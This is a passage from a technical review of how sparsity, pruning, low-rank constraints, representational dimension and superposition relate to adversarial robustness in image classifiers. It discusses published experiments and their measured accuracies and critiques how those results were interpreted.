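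In this account, pressure towards robustness produces sparsity. This does not imply that imposing sparsity makes a network robust, since the rule k-winners-take-all uses to silence units also introduces discontinuities. The experiments test the explanation of sparsity. Two changes to the architecture made the activations of ViT-Base and T5-Base about 50% sparser in training and at least 36% sparser in testing. In other experiments, activations could become dense while the gradients stayed sparse, which supports the view that sparse gradients are more basic. None of these experiments measured accuracy on attacked images. The theory concerns very small changes at a hidden layer, and an attacker may be able to produce much larger ones there by changing the pixels slightly.

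### Removing weights instead of activity

Weight pruning permanently deletes connections, but this does not necessarily make a network's activity sparser. Some researchers train transformers with few non-zero weights to make them easier to interpret, and this does not necessarily make their activity sparser either.

Dhillon and colleagues kept only the largest weights of their trained network and found that it was no more robust to attacks. They point out that the attacker can compute the gradient of the pruned network, and that disturbances still travel through the remaining weights. Heavy pruning also quickly reduced accuracy on clean images. They did not retrain the network after pruning, which could have changed the result. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which compressed networks were more robust to attacks.

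*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removes weights that are useful only for a particular style of image, such as photographs or sketches. With 80% of its weights removed, the network did better under attack than the full one at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. The paper suggests that gradient attacks may also exploit the deleted weights, but notes that sensitivity to style and sensitivity to attack are different quantities. A comparison with a network that had lost 80% of its weights at random, and was equally accurate on clean images, would be needed to separate the effect of removing these particular weights from the effect of having fewer weights.

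## Experiments on the dimension of representations

In Leavitt and Morcos's networks, class selectivity and representational dimension changed together, so the experiments could not show which matters for robustness. Other researchers have changed dimension more directly. Some find that low-dimensional networks resist attacks better, but others find that compressing a network creates a few very sensitive directions that an attacker can exploit.

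Some studies limit the dimension of a layer's activations, and others limit the rank of its weight matrix. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions. Low rank does not guarantee low-dimensional activations. For example, if a matrix of rank 1 produces the summed inputs (t, −t), ReLU turns them into (t, 0) when t is positive and (0, −t) when t is negative, so the activations vary in two directions.

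### Limiting the activations

The largest reported benefit comes from Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*. They added two terms to the training loss, computed from the activations $a_i$ of one layer on $n$ images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|W^{\top}(a_i+b)-(a_i+b)\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|1-\|a_i\|\big|$$

Here $b$ is a learned shift and $W$ is a learned matrix whose rank may not exceed a chosen number. The first term is small only if $W$ nearly reproduces the activations, which requires them to lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The second term prevents the network from making the first term small by shrinking all its activations towards zero. $W$ and $b$ are used only during training, so the finished network has its usual architecture.

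Sanyal and colleagues applied this to the layer before the output, with a maximum rank of 100. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. For the transferred attacks, they made the adversarial examples using an ordinary network. Accuracy on clean images was about 95% throughout.

| Network | Attack | Limit 8/255 | Limit 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | direct | 31.0 | 4.5 |
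| ResNet50, low-rank | direct | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| ResNet50, low-rank | transferred | 56.8 | 20.6 |
| ResNet18, ordinary | direct | 26.7 | 2.3 |
| ResNet18, low-rank | direct | 31.3 | 15.7 |
| ResNet18, low-rank | transferred | 60.8 | 23.6 |

The ResNet50 results show two of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Transferred examples reduced accuracy far more than a direct attack did, and raising the limit from 8/255 to 20/255 hardly made the direct attack more effective. The network's true accuracy at 20/255 is therefore at most 20.6%, not 76.6%. Sanyal and colleagues also concluded that limiting activations works much better than pruning or constraining weights, but they based this on the same inflated figures.

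The ResNet18 results do not show these signs, and the gain at 8/255 is much smaller, at about five points. Even this gain was measured with a weak attack. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) used the same dataset, perturbation limit and number of steps, and reduced an ordinary ResNet18's accuracy to 0%, not 26.7%.

The results on random noise are more reliable because they do not depend on an attack. When Sanyal and colleagues added strong noise to each pixel with a probability of 40%, the low-rank term raised ResNet18's accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1% and ResNet50's from 69.7% to 75.1%.

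They also built the limit into the network, as an extra low-rank linear layer at the same position. This version was no more robust than an ordinary network, and sometimes less. They suggest that the extra layer interferes with early training, because the gradient must pass through an untrained low-rank matrix that can cancel useful directions. Whatever the reason, networks with the same limit on rank differed in robustness.

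A limit of 100 was not very restrictive, because even in the ordinary networks, about ten directions held most of the variance at this layer. The added term mainly removed the small amount of variance outside them.

### Limiting the weights

In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) penalised the weights instead. One penalty was the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours zeros, and another was the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours low rank. They tested a small network on handwritten digits and a convolutional network on pictures of clothing, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.05.

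These attacks made ordinary networks misclassify nearly all the images they had previously classified correctly. The penalties substantially reduced this share, though by less than adversarial training did. Accuracy on unperturbed images of clothing fell from 90.4% to 84.0% under the strongest penalty. However, both penalties make the weights smaller overall, which can reduce a network's sensitivity whatever its rank, so this experiment does not show that low rank caused the benefit.

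Goldblum and colleagues tested the claim on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. They lowered the rank by repeatedly replacing the weight matrices of a trained network with low-rank approximations and retraining it. They raised the rank by clipping the singular values during further training, which made them more equal. They measured effective rank, the sum of the singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and a single non-zero one gives 1. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 20-step PGD attacks.

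| Training | Rank | Clean images | Limit 1/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unchanged | 94.66 | 31.98 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | lowered | 94.44 | 31.53 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | raised | 93.66 | 22.01 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | unchanged | 79.37 | 74.27 | 35.38 |
| Adversarial | lowered | 78.34 | 73.19 | 33.68 |
| Adversarial | raised | 80.00 | 74.92 | 35.55 |

Lowering the rank did not help in either case, which contradicts Langenberg and colleagues. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank plays little or no role in practice. This is fair for the adversarially trained networks, where the differences are under two points. But raising the rank of an ordinary network reduced its accuracy at 1/255 by ten points. In a version of ResNet18 without the usual shortcuts between layers, accuracy fell by more than twelve points.

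### How compression can create sensitive directions

Low-rank training can also make networks more fragile. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the condition number of a weight matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. Suppose a matrix has singular values 3 and 0.1, so its condition number is 30. A signal of length 1 in the weak direction produces an output of length 0.1, while a disturbance of length 0.05 in the strong direction produces a larger output, of length 0.15. If the singular values were 1.1 and 0.9, the same signal would produce 0.9 and the same disturbance only about 0.055.

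A multilayer network can magnify a relative change to its input by at most the product of its layers' condition numbers, times a factor for the activation functions. The true magnification may be much smaller, because the direction one layer magnifies most rarely lines up with that of the next.

Savostianova and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image network, on handwritten digits and used three existing low-rank methods to remove 80% of its parameters. The condition numbers rose moderately in the full network but drastically in the low-rank ones. They argue that the remaining singular values have to grow very large to make up for the missing parameters.

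Their remedy keeps the rank low but controls the singular values. They write each weight matrix as $W = USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is a small square matrix. During training, they keep all the singular values of $S$ between $s-\varepsilon$ and $s+\varepsilon$, so the condition number cannot exceed

$$\frac{s+\varepsilon}{s-\varepsilon}$$

With $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum is about 1.2. They report that these networks match or exceed the original full network on both clean and attacked images. If so, the damage comes from very uneven singular values, not from low rank itself.

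Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, extend this argument to networks that are merely compressible, meaning that a few units or a few singular values dominate a layer. For an $h \times h$ weight matrix in which $k$ singular values dominate, they prove that

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

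The left side is the largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. On the right, $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, $\epsilon$ is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside the top $k$, and the $k$-th singular value is $1-\beta$ times the largest.

The proof is short. Each of the top $k$ singular values is at least $1-\beta$ times the largest, so the largest is at most their sum divided by $k(1-\beta)$. Their sum is $1-\epsilon$ times the total of all the singular values, and that total is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F$.

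For example, suppose two matrices each have $\|W\|_F$ of about 1. One has four singular values of 0.5, and the other has one of 0.97 and three of 0.14. The second is easier to compress, but it can stretch a disturbance almost twice as much. The formula gives 0.5 for the first, which is exact, and about 1.4 for the second, well above the true value of 0.97. An upper limit alone does not prove that a compressible layer is sensitive, so Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower limits with similar implications.

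The factor $\|W\|_F$ may help explain the conflict with Langenberg and colleagues. A penalty that makes a matrix more compressible while shrinking all its weights can leave the largest singular value unchanged or even reduce it.

Across several datasets, architectures and ways of inducing compressibility, Barsbey and colleagues found that compressible networks were more vulnerable. The effect persisted under adversarial training and when they transferred networks to new tasks. It also contributed to universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many images. This fits the explanation, since a layer with one dominant direction amplifies the same disturbance in every image.

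### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues added a bottleneck to vision transformers to test whether the superposition found in their toy models also shapes attacks on real images. Just before the output, a linear layer compresses the representation into $m$ dimensions, and a second linear layer converts these dimensions into logits for $k$ classes. They trained the networks from scratch, with five random initializations for each bottleneck width.

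For each successful attack $\delta$ from class $s$ to class $t$, they calculated two profiles across the classes. The predicted profile, taken from the output weights alone, is the overlap of each class direction $w_c$ with the difference between the target's direction and the source's. The actual profile is the effect that the change to the pixels should have on each logit $z_c$, according to the gradient:

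$$r_c = w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$$

They then correlated the two profiles, leaving out $s$ and $t$ because the attack's goal fixes the signs of those entries. On CIFAR-10, the correlation averaged 0.89 for $m = 2$ and fell to 0.16 for $m = 10$. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 for $m = 20$ to 0.34 for $m = 100$. In a network with a narrow bottleneck, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car may therefore also lower the horse logit and raise the ship logit, as expected from the class directions.

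This correlation describes the structure of attacks, not how often they succeed. A separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks at 2/255, provides accuracies (in percent) for comparison. The mean overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class directions.

| m | Clean images | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Mean overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
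| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Widening the bottleneck greatly reduced the overlap between class directions, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. Accuracy under attack, unlike accuracy on corrupted images, does not follow clean accuracy, which Stevinson and colleagues see as evidence that vulnerability is not simply a result of reduced capacity. But if overlap were the main cause of vulnerability, accuracy under attack should have improved much more as the overlap fell. Attackers may be exploiting weaknesses in the earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not remove. The attack may also be too strong to reveal a difference, and testing with smaller perturbation limits would help settle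 this.

The fall in clean accuracy does not explain the correlations. In the runs Stevinson and colleagues used to measure them, the vision transformers' clean accuracy ranged from 58.7% at $m = 2$ to 89.3% at $m = 10$. The ResNet50 networks' clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, yet the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. They list no accuracy under attack for these networks.

Part of the trend may follow from the correlation measure itself. The logits are linear in the bottleneck's activations, so $a_c$ equals $w_c \cdot \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the shift in those activations that the gradient predicts. Both profiles therefore use the same class directions, and the correlation roughly measures whether $\Delta h$ points along $w_t - w_s$. This alignment is more likely to occur by chance in two dimensions than in many. If the class directions were evenly spread and $\Delta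 h$ pointed in a random direction within 90 degrees of $w_t - w_s$, the average correlation in two dimensions would be about 0.64. The measured 0.89 is clearly higher, so the attacks follow the class directions, but the contrast with wide bottlenecks partly reflects the number of dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues also removed the bottleneck and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They measured the dimension of the representation by the 95% rule:

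| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Ordinary training choices can thus have an effect similar to that of a bottleneck, though not an identical one: a measured dimension of 10 corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 here, while a ten-dimensional bottleneck gives 0.16. Weight decay also changes more than dimension, and Stevinson and colleagues do not report clean accuracy or accuracy under attack for these runs, so the results do not show that stronger weight decay makes a network easier to fool.

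The overlap between classes may also depend on how easily the network distinguishes them. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together consistently across runs. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer trained on millions of other images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs.

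### Variance that falls off as 1/n

A single number for dimension doesn't show how the variance is distributed, and studies inspired by the visual cortex look at the whole distribution. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at images. They ranked the directions of the neurons' activity by variance and found that the variance of the n-th direction was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the second direction had about half the variance of the first and the tenth had about a tenth.

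The table shows what this means for a code with 1,000 directions:

| Variance of the n-th direction | Participation ratio | Directions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all n | 1,000 | 950 |
| Proportional to 1/n | about 34 | about 690 |
| Proportional to 1/n² | about 2.5 | 12 |

A 1/n code therefore has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Stringer and colleagues proved that in very large networks, the variance must fall faster than $n^{-(1+2/d)}$ for the code to vary smoothly with the input, where $d$ is the dimension of the set of inputs. When $d$ is large, this limit is close to 1/n. If the variance falls more slowly than the limit, tiny changes to the image can change the code abruptly, but if it falls much faster, the code can represent less detail. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that 1/n balances smoothness and detail.

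Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits. They left the first directions alone and, from the tenth onwards, penalised any departure of the variance $\lambda_n$ from a target $\gamma_n$ proportional to 1/n:

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)$$

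The second term adds a further penalty when the variance is too large, because a slow decline is the more harmful error in theory.

In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty produced a spectrum close to 1/n and made the network significantly more robust to both FGSM and 40-step PGD, without adversarial training. It also greatly increased the number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variance. The more robust network therefore had the higher-dimensional code, the opposite of what the work of Sanyal and colleagues would suggest.

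Higher dimension did not always help. Nassar and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network with three hidden layers, rescaling its activity so that every direction had the same variance. This raised the layer's dimension as far as possible but made the network more fragile. Imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer did not restore the network's robustness.

The effect of the penalty also depended on which layers it was applied to. Without whitening, a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer alone did not change the robustness of a fully connected network, but applying the penalty to all three layers improved it. In a convolutional network, applying the penalty to the last layer was enough to improve robustness.

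A 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness. Nassar and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at each image, and these networks were more robust to attacks although their spectra did not follow 1/n. Against white noise, the convolutional network with the 1/n penalty did better than the one with the gradient penalty. Nassar and colleagues tested only simple digit images, with three random starting points per network. They also used only gradient attacks, so some of the apparent robustness could be gradient masking.

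### Needed and unneeded directions

Many of these results make sense if robustness depends on which directions a network loses. Removing a direction the task doesn't need takes away one way to disturb the output, but squeezing the features it does need into too few directions makes them overlap, which gives an attacker more ways to disturb each one.

The same reduction in dimension can make a network more robust or less robust. Suppose a network computes the gap between two classes by applying the weights (−1, 1, 1, −1) to four activations, but only the first two vary on real images. Training need not remove the other two weights, because they never affect the answer on those images. An attacker who can change the four activations by a vector of length 0.2 can shift the gap by up to 0.4. If the network drops the last two activations, the weights become (−1, 1) and the largest shift falls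 to about 0.28.

Compressing the four-class toy classifier from four dimensions to two made it less robust, raising the largest shift from 0.28 to 0.4. The other network also lost two dimensions but became more robust.

Langenberg and colleagues prove a version of the favourable case for a linear classifier with weights $w$. If an attacker can change each coordinate of the input by up to $\varepsilon$, the score shifts by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. When all real data lie in a subspace, projecting $w$ onto it leaves their scores unchanged. For example, if real inputs have the form $(x, 0)$ and the weights are $(1, 1)$, projection changes the weights to $(1, 0)$ and halves the largest possible shift.

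The projection can also increase the largest shift. If real inputs lie along the direction (2, 1) and the weights are (1, 0), the projected weights are (0.8, 0.4), and the largest shift rises from $\varepsilon$ to 1.2$\varepsilon$. Langenberg and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the projection not spread the weights more evenly over the inputs. This condition is unnecessary if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, because a projection never lengthens a vector.

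Certified defences provide further support that does not depend on the strength of an attack. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) used the fact that natural images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace to obtain better robustness guarantees on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than leading methods of the time.

The distinction also fits the two harmful ways of raising dimension. Whitening amplifies weak directions until they vary as much as the strong ones, whether or not they carry useful information. Goldblum and colleagues made the singular values of a trained network more equal, which similarly gives more relative weight to directions that the network had kept weak. The 1/n penalty also strengthened weak directions but improved robustness, which fits the distinction only if those directions carried useful information. Nassar and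 colleagues found that the resulting networks responded to smoother, larger patterns in the images, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

Two results do not fit well. Goldblum and colleagues lowered the rank of ordinary networks with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so the directions they removed were presumably unneeded. Robustness did not improve, perhaps because those directions were too weak to help an attacker. In the vision transformers, narrowing the bottleneck from ten dimensions to two lowered clean accuracy by more than 30 points, so it clearly removed needed information, but accuracy under attack hardly changed.

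The distinction is also incomplete, because a network can keep the right directions and still amplify them very unevenly. Savostianova and colleagues' low-rank networks became more robust when their singular values were nearly equal, even though their rank did not increase. Equal singular values hurt Goldblum and colleagues' ordinary networks, however. The results may differ because a low-rank matrix has few unneeded directions left to amplify.

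To test the distinction, researchers could first measure how much each direction of a layer contributes to accuracy on clean images. They could then reduce two copies of the network to the same dimension, one by removing the least useful directions and the other by forcing the useful directions to share dimensions. They would need to keep the size and spread of the singular values equal between the copies and use adaptive attacks at several perturbation limits. If the first copy became more robust and the second less robust, dimension alone could not explain the difference.

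## What robust training does to a network's internal code

If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, training that makes it robust should reduce the overlap. Researchers can test this on large image classifiers, where they cannot directly set the overlap but can choose how to train. They train one network on ordinary images and another on adversarial examples, and compare the two internal codes.

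If adversarial training reduced superposition, that would support the claim that superposition causes vulnerability but would not prove it. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and it discourages the network from using patterns that a small change to the image can reverse. Either effect could leave the network with fewer features to store, which would reduce their overlap as a by-product.

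An increase in superposition would refute the simple version of the account, in which robustness always requires giving up superposition. It would not refute the whole account, because a network might become robust by rearranging its features or blocking more of the interference.

### Toy networks trained on attacks

Gorton and Lewis first made the comparison on their toy networks, which store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained a second set of networks at the same feature densities, weighting errors on clean and attacked inputs equally. The attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of its length.

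At a given density, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the mean interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features at once in the ordinary network, but in the robust network they activated about as few as clean inputs did.

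The number of features per dimension does not explain all of the gain, because the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. This fits Gorton and Lewis's conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others, but they also found very similar arrangements in robust and ordinary networks trained at the same density. The robust networks may have gained some protection in another way, such as by raising the thresholds that block weak interference.

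Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment to find out which features disappear. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction vector was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones at all four densities tested, which ranged from 10% to 22%. Elimadi chose this range because the difference was consistent there. At densities of 30% or more, both kinds of network drop most features, and at 2% or less, both keep all of them.

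In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every density, whereas ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two lowest densities. Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, and concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding them.

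This result is unsurprising given the sizes of the features. At a density of 12%, an input contains three or four strong features on average and has a length of about 10, so the attacker can change it by about 1. Weak features are never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake one with a fifth of that change. Non-robust features in photographs may not be so much weaker than robust ones.

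Elimadi's result also makes it more plausible that the fall in superposition is a by-product. The networks may have dropped the weak features because an attacker could rewrite them directly, whether or not they interfered with other features. Training the same networks with 100 dimensions, where no features need to overlap, would show whether they still drop the weak features. Elimadi reports more harmful overlaps for dropped features than for kept ones, but that calculation rescales all directions to the same length, and the direction of a feature that the network has reduced to almost nothing may be arbitrary.

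### Reconstruction error in robust ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18 networks that another team had trained on ImageNet against attacks of four strengths, including zero. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of each network's four main stages, with eight latents per channel. They first standardised the activations, because their scale differs between networks. With 8, 16 or 32 active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

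Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower reconstruction error as evidence of less superposition. A layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and more of them are active on each input. The features also overlap more, which makes it harder to tell which ones are active. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would lower the error.

An SAE's reconstruction error can vary even when a layer has no superposition. Suppose a layer has 32 units and 32 features, each with its own unit. An SAE with eight active latents can reconstruct the layer perfectly if every input activates eight features equally, but it misses half of the activation vector's squared length if every input activates 16. Lower error in a robust network may therefore mean that it activates fewer features at a time. Its activations may also vary in fewer directions or contain less fine detail that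 a sparse code cannot capture. Shi and colleagues also conclude that untested confounds limit what this measure can show about feature counts and interference.

A simple control would be to reconstruct the same activations from their 8, 16 or 32 strongest principal components. If the robust networks had an equally large advantage there, the SAE result would mostly reflect a difference in dimension.

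Gorton and Lewis also counted how many latents were active on clean and attacked images, using 100,000 images for each condition:

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

A correction in September 2025 fixed a bug in the plotting code for this comparison, which had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. The revised text still gives a 2.8-fold increase for PGD in the last stage, which matches the counts in the table.

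The increase is consistent with PGD exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer. But an SAE may also activate extra latents on any input unlike its training data, and PGD may produce unusually large activations near the output, where it pushes the network towards a wrong class. Random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison, as would the same counts for the robust networks.

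### A count of effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, approached the question with a different measure and found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They also train an SAE on a layer, but they look at how evenly its activity is spread over the latents. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on input $s$, the latent's share of the total activity is

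$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of units $N$ gives the measure of superposition:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Suppose four latents describe a layer of two units. If each has a quarter of the activity, $F$ is 4 and $\psi$ is 2. If their shares are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, $F$ is about 3.4 and $\psi$ is about 1.7, because latents with little activity contribute less to $F$. Bereska and colleagues call it superposition when $\psi$ is above 1.

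To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five units. They compared the superposition calculated from each network's weights with an SAE-based estimate, and the correlation was 0.94. They also compressed small transformers that sort or reverse sequences, tasks in which features are rarely inactive and superposition should not help. As expected, $\psi$ rose only to about 1, and further compression made the networks fail.

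A high correlation shows that the measure ranks toy networks correctly, but the counts may still be wrong. The count depends on the SAE's settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the researchers added latents, because the SAE split single features into several. With a stronger penalty, it levelled off. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings. The formula also ignores the angles between the latents' directions, so it does not measure interference itself.

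Their dropout experiment shows how redundancy affects the measure. Dropout silences randomly chosen units during training, which encourages a network to spread each feature over several units. The count fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%, although a measure of superposition might be expected to rise when each unit takes part in more features.

Bereska and colleagues propose that the copies take up room that other features could have used, so the network stores fewer features. Copies don't add to the count, because units that always carry the same feature together form a single direction, which one latent can represent. Dropout affected wide networks less than narrow ones, which supports this explanation. But dropout also lowered accuracy, so some features may have disappeared because the networks learned the task less well.

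### Easy tasks, hard tasks and spare capacity

For the main test, Bereska and colleagues trained networks against PGD attacks of increasing strength. They trained some networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with between two and ten classes, and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured each network on clean images and on attacks as strong as those used in its training.

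On two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it reduced the number by up to 60%, especially in the early layers. With three classes, training on weak attacks raised the number, while training on stronger ones lowered it. The number also tended to fall more for images of clothing, which are harder to classify than digits.

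Greater width had the opposite effect to greater task difficulty. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times their original number. The gain in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

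Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while one that is short of capacity loses features. Most of the evidence fits this pattern, but two-class networks occasionally had fewer effective features than three-class ones, and fully connected and convolutional networks lost features in different layers for unknown reasons. The trend with width in ResNet-18 is also based on only four widths. And a network with eight units may fail to learn the task at all under strong attacks, which would lower its feature count even if resisting attacks did not require losing features.

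The SAEs had four latents per unit, and $F$ cannot exceed the number of latents, so $\psi$ cannot exceed 4. A layer whose feature count quadrupled, the largest increase, must have started with a $\psi$ of 1 or less, which is not superposition by the researchers' definition. At least some of the new features therefore used capacity that ordinary training had left free. This growth does not contradict the idea that overlap makes networks vulnerable, since features need not overlap when there is capacity for them.

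### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes |
| Networks | ResNet18 | Small networks and ResNet-18, in several widths |
| Measure | Reconstruction error with a fixed number of active latents | Evenness of activity across latents |
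| Latents | 8 per channel | 4 per unit or channel |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error, read as less superposition | More or fewer effective features, depending on task, width and layer |

Much of the disagreement may come from how difficult the tasks were relative to the networks' capacity. Gorton and Lewis may have studied only networks with little spare capacity. A thousand classes are a lot for a ResNet18, so Bereska and colleagues would also predict a loss of features on ImageNet. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks are short of capacity by design, with up to five features per dimension.

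The two measures can also move in opposite directions in the same network. Take the layer of 32 units again, and suppose ordinary training gives it 16 features that are equally active on every input. Robust training replaces them with 32 features, used equally often, with eight active at a time. The number of effective features doubles, while the reconstruction error with eight latents falls from half the squared length to zero. Bereska and colleagues would report more features, and Gorton and Lewis would report less superposition, although the features don't overlap under either kind of training.

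A change in the scale of the activations could have a similar effect. Bereska and colleagues used a fixed sparsity penalty of 0.1, which in the simplest case sets to zero any latent whose feature has a strength below 0.05. If robust training multiplied all activations by ten, a feature with a strength of 0.02 would rise to 0.2 and be counted, though the code had not otherwise changed. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations to avoid such problems, but Bereska and colleagues list no such step among their SAE settings.

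Separating these explanations would require applying both measures to the same networks, including robust ImageNet networks of several widths, with standardised activations. The results so far contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features, but they do not establish whether it reduces the overlap between features.

### Feature purification

Robust training might also leave the features unchanged and clean up how units detect them. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that this happens in a simplified setting. Each $d$-dimensional input combines about $k$ of $d$ possible features, which have orthogonal directions $M_1, \dots, M_d$. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features' strengths, with weights $w^*_j$. There are no more features than dimensions, so the data do not force any superposition.

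Allen-Zhu and Li show that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network produces many units with weights of roughly the form

$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} w^*_i M_i$$

The unit mostly detects feature $j$, but it also responds very slightly to all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this second part a dense mixture. It arises because all the features are weakly correlated with the label, so each gradient descent step adds a little of every feature to the unit's weights.

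Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which 25 are present in each input at a strength of 0.2, and that each $w^*_i$ is 1 or −1. The unit then gives each of the other features a weight of 0.0025 or −0.0025. On an ordinary input, the contributions of the other features present partly cancel and add up to about 0.0025, which is small compared with the 0.2 from the unit's own feature. An attacker who can change the input by a fifth of its length can alter all 10,000 features by 0.002 each, matching the sign of each feature's weight in the mixture. This shifts the unit's input by 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.0025 = 0.05, twenty times the contribution of the other features on an ordinary input. Other units contain much the same mixture, so their shifts push the output in the same direction.

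Ordinary training does not remove the mixtures, even with unlimited data, because they barely affect the network's output on the training examples. Adversarial training removes them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it makes the network robust to every input change up to a certain size while altering the weights only slightly. The network keeps its existing features and learns no new ones.

Unlike Elimadi's account, their theory therefore predicts robustness without a change in the number of features. It also shows how a measure of overlap could mislead. In the numerical example, the weights of two such units have a dot product of about 0.07 before purification, because they contain the same mixture, and close to zero afterwards. Interference measured from the weights would therefore fall, although the features themselves were at right angles throughout. Purer units would also fit Leavitt and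 Morcos's finding that PGD training raises class selectivity.

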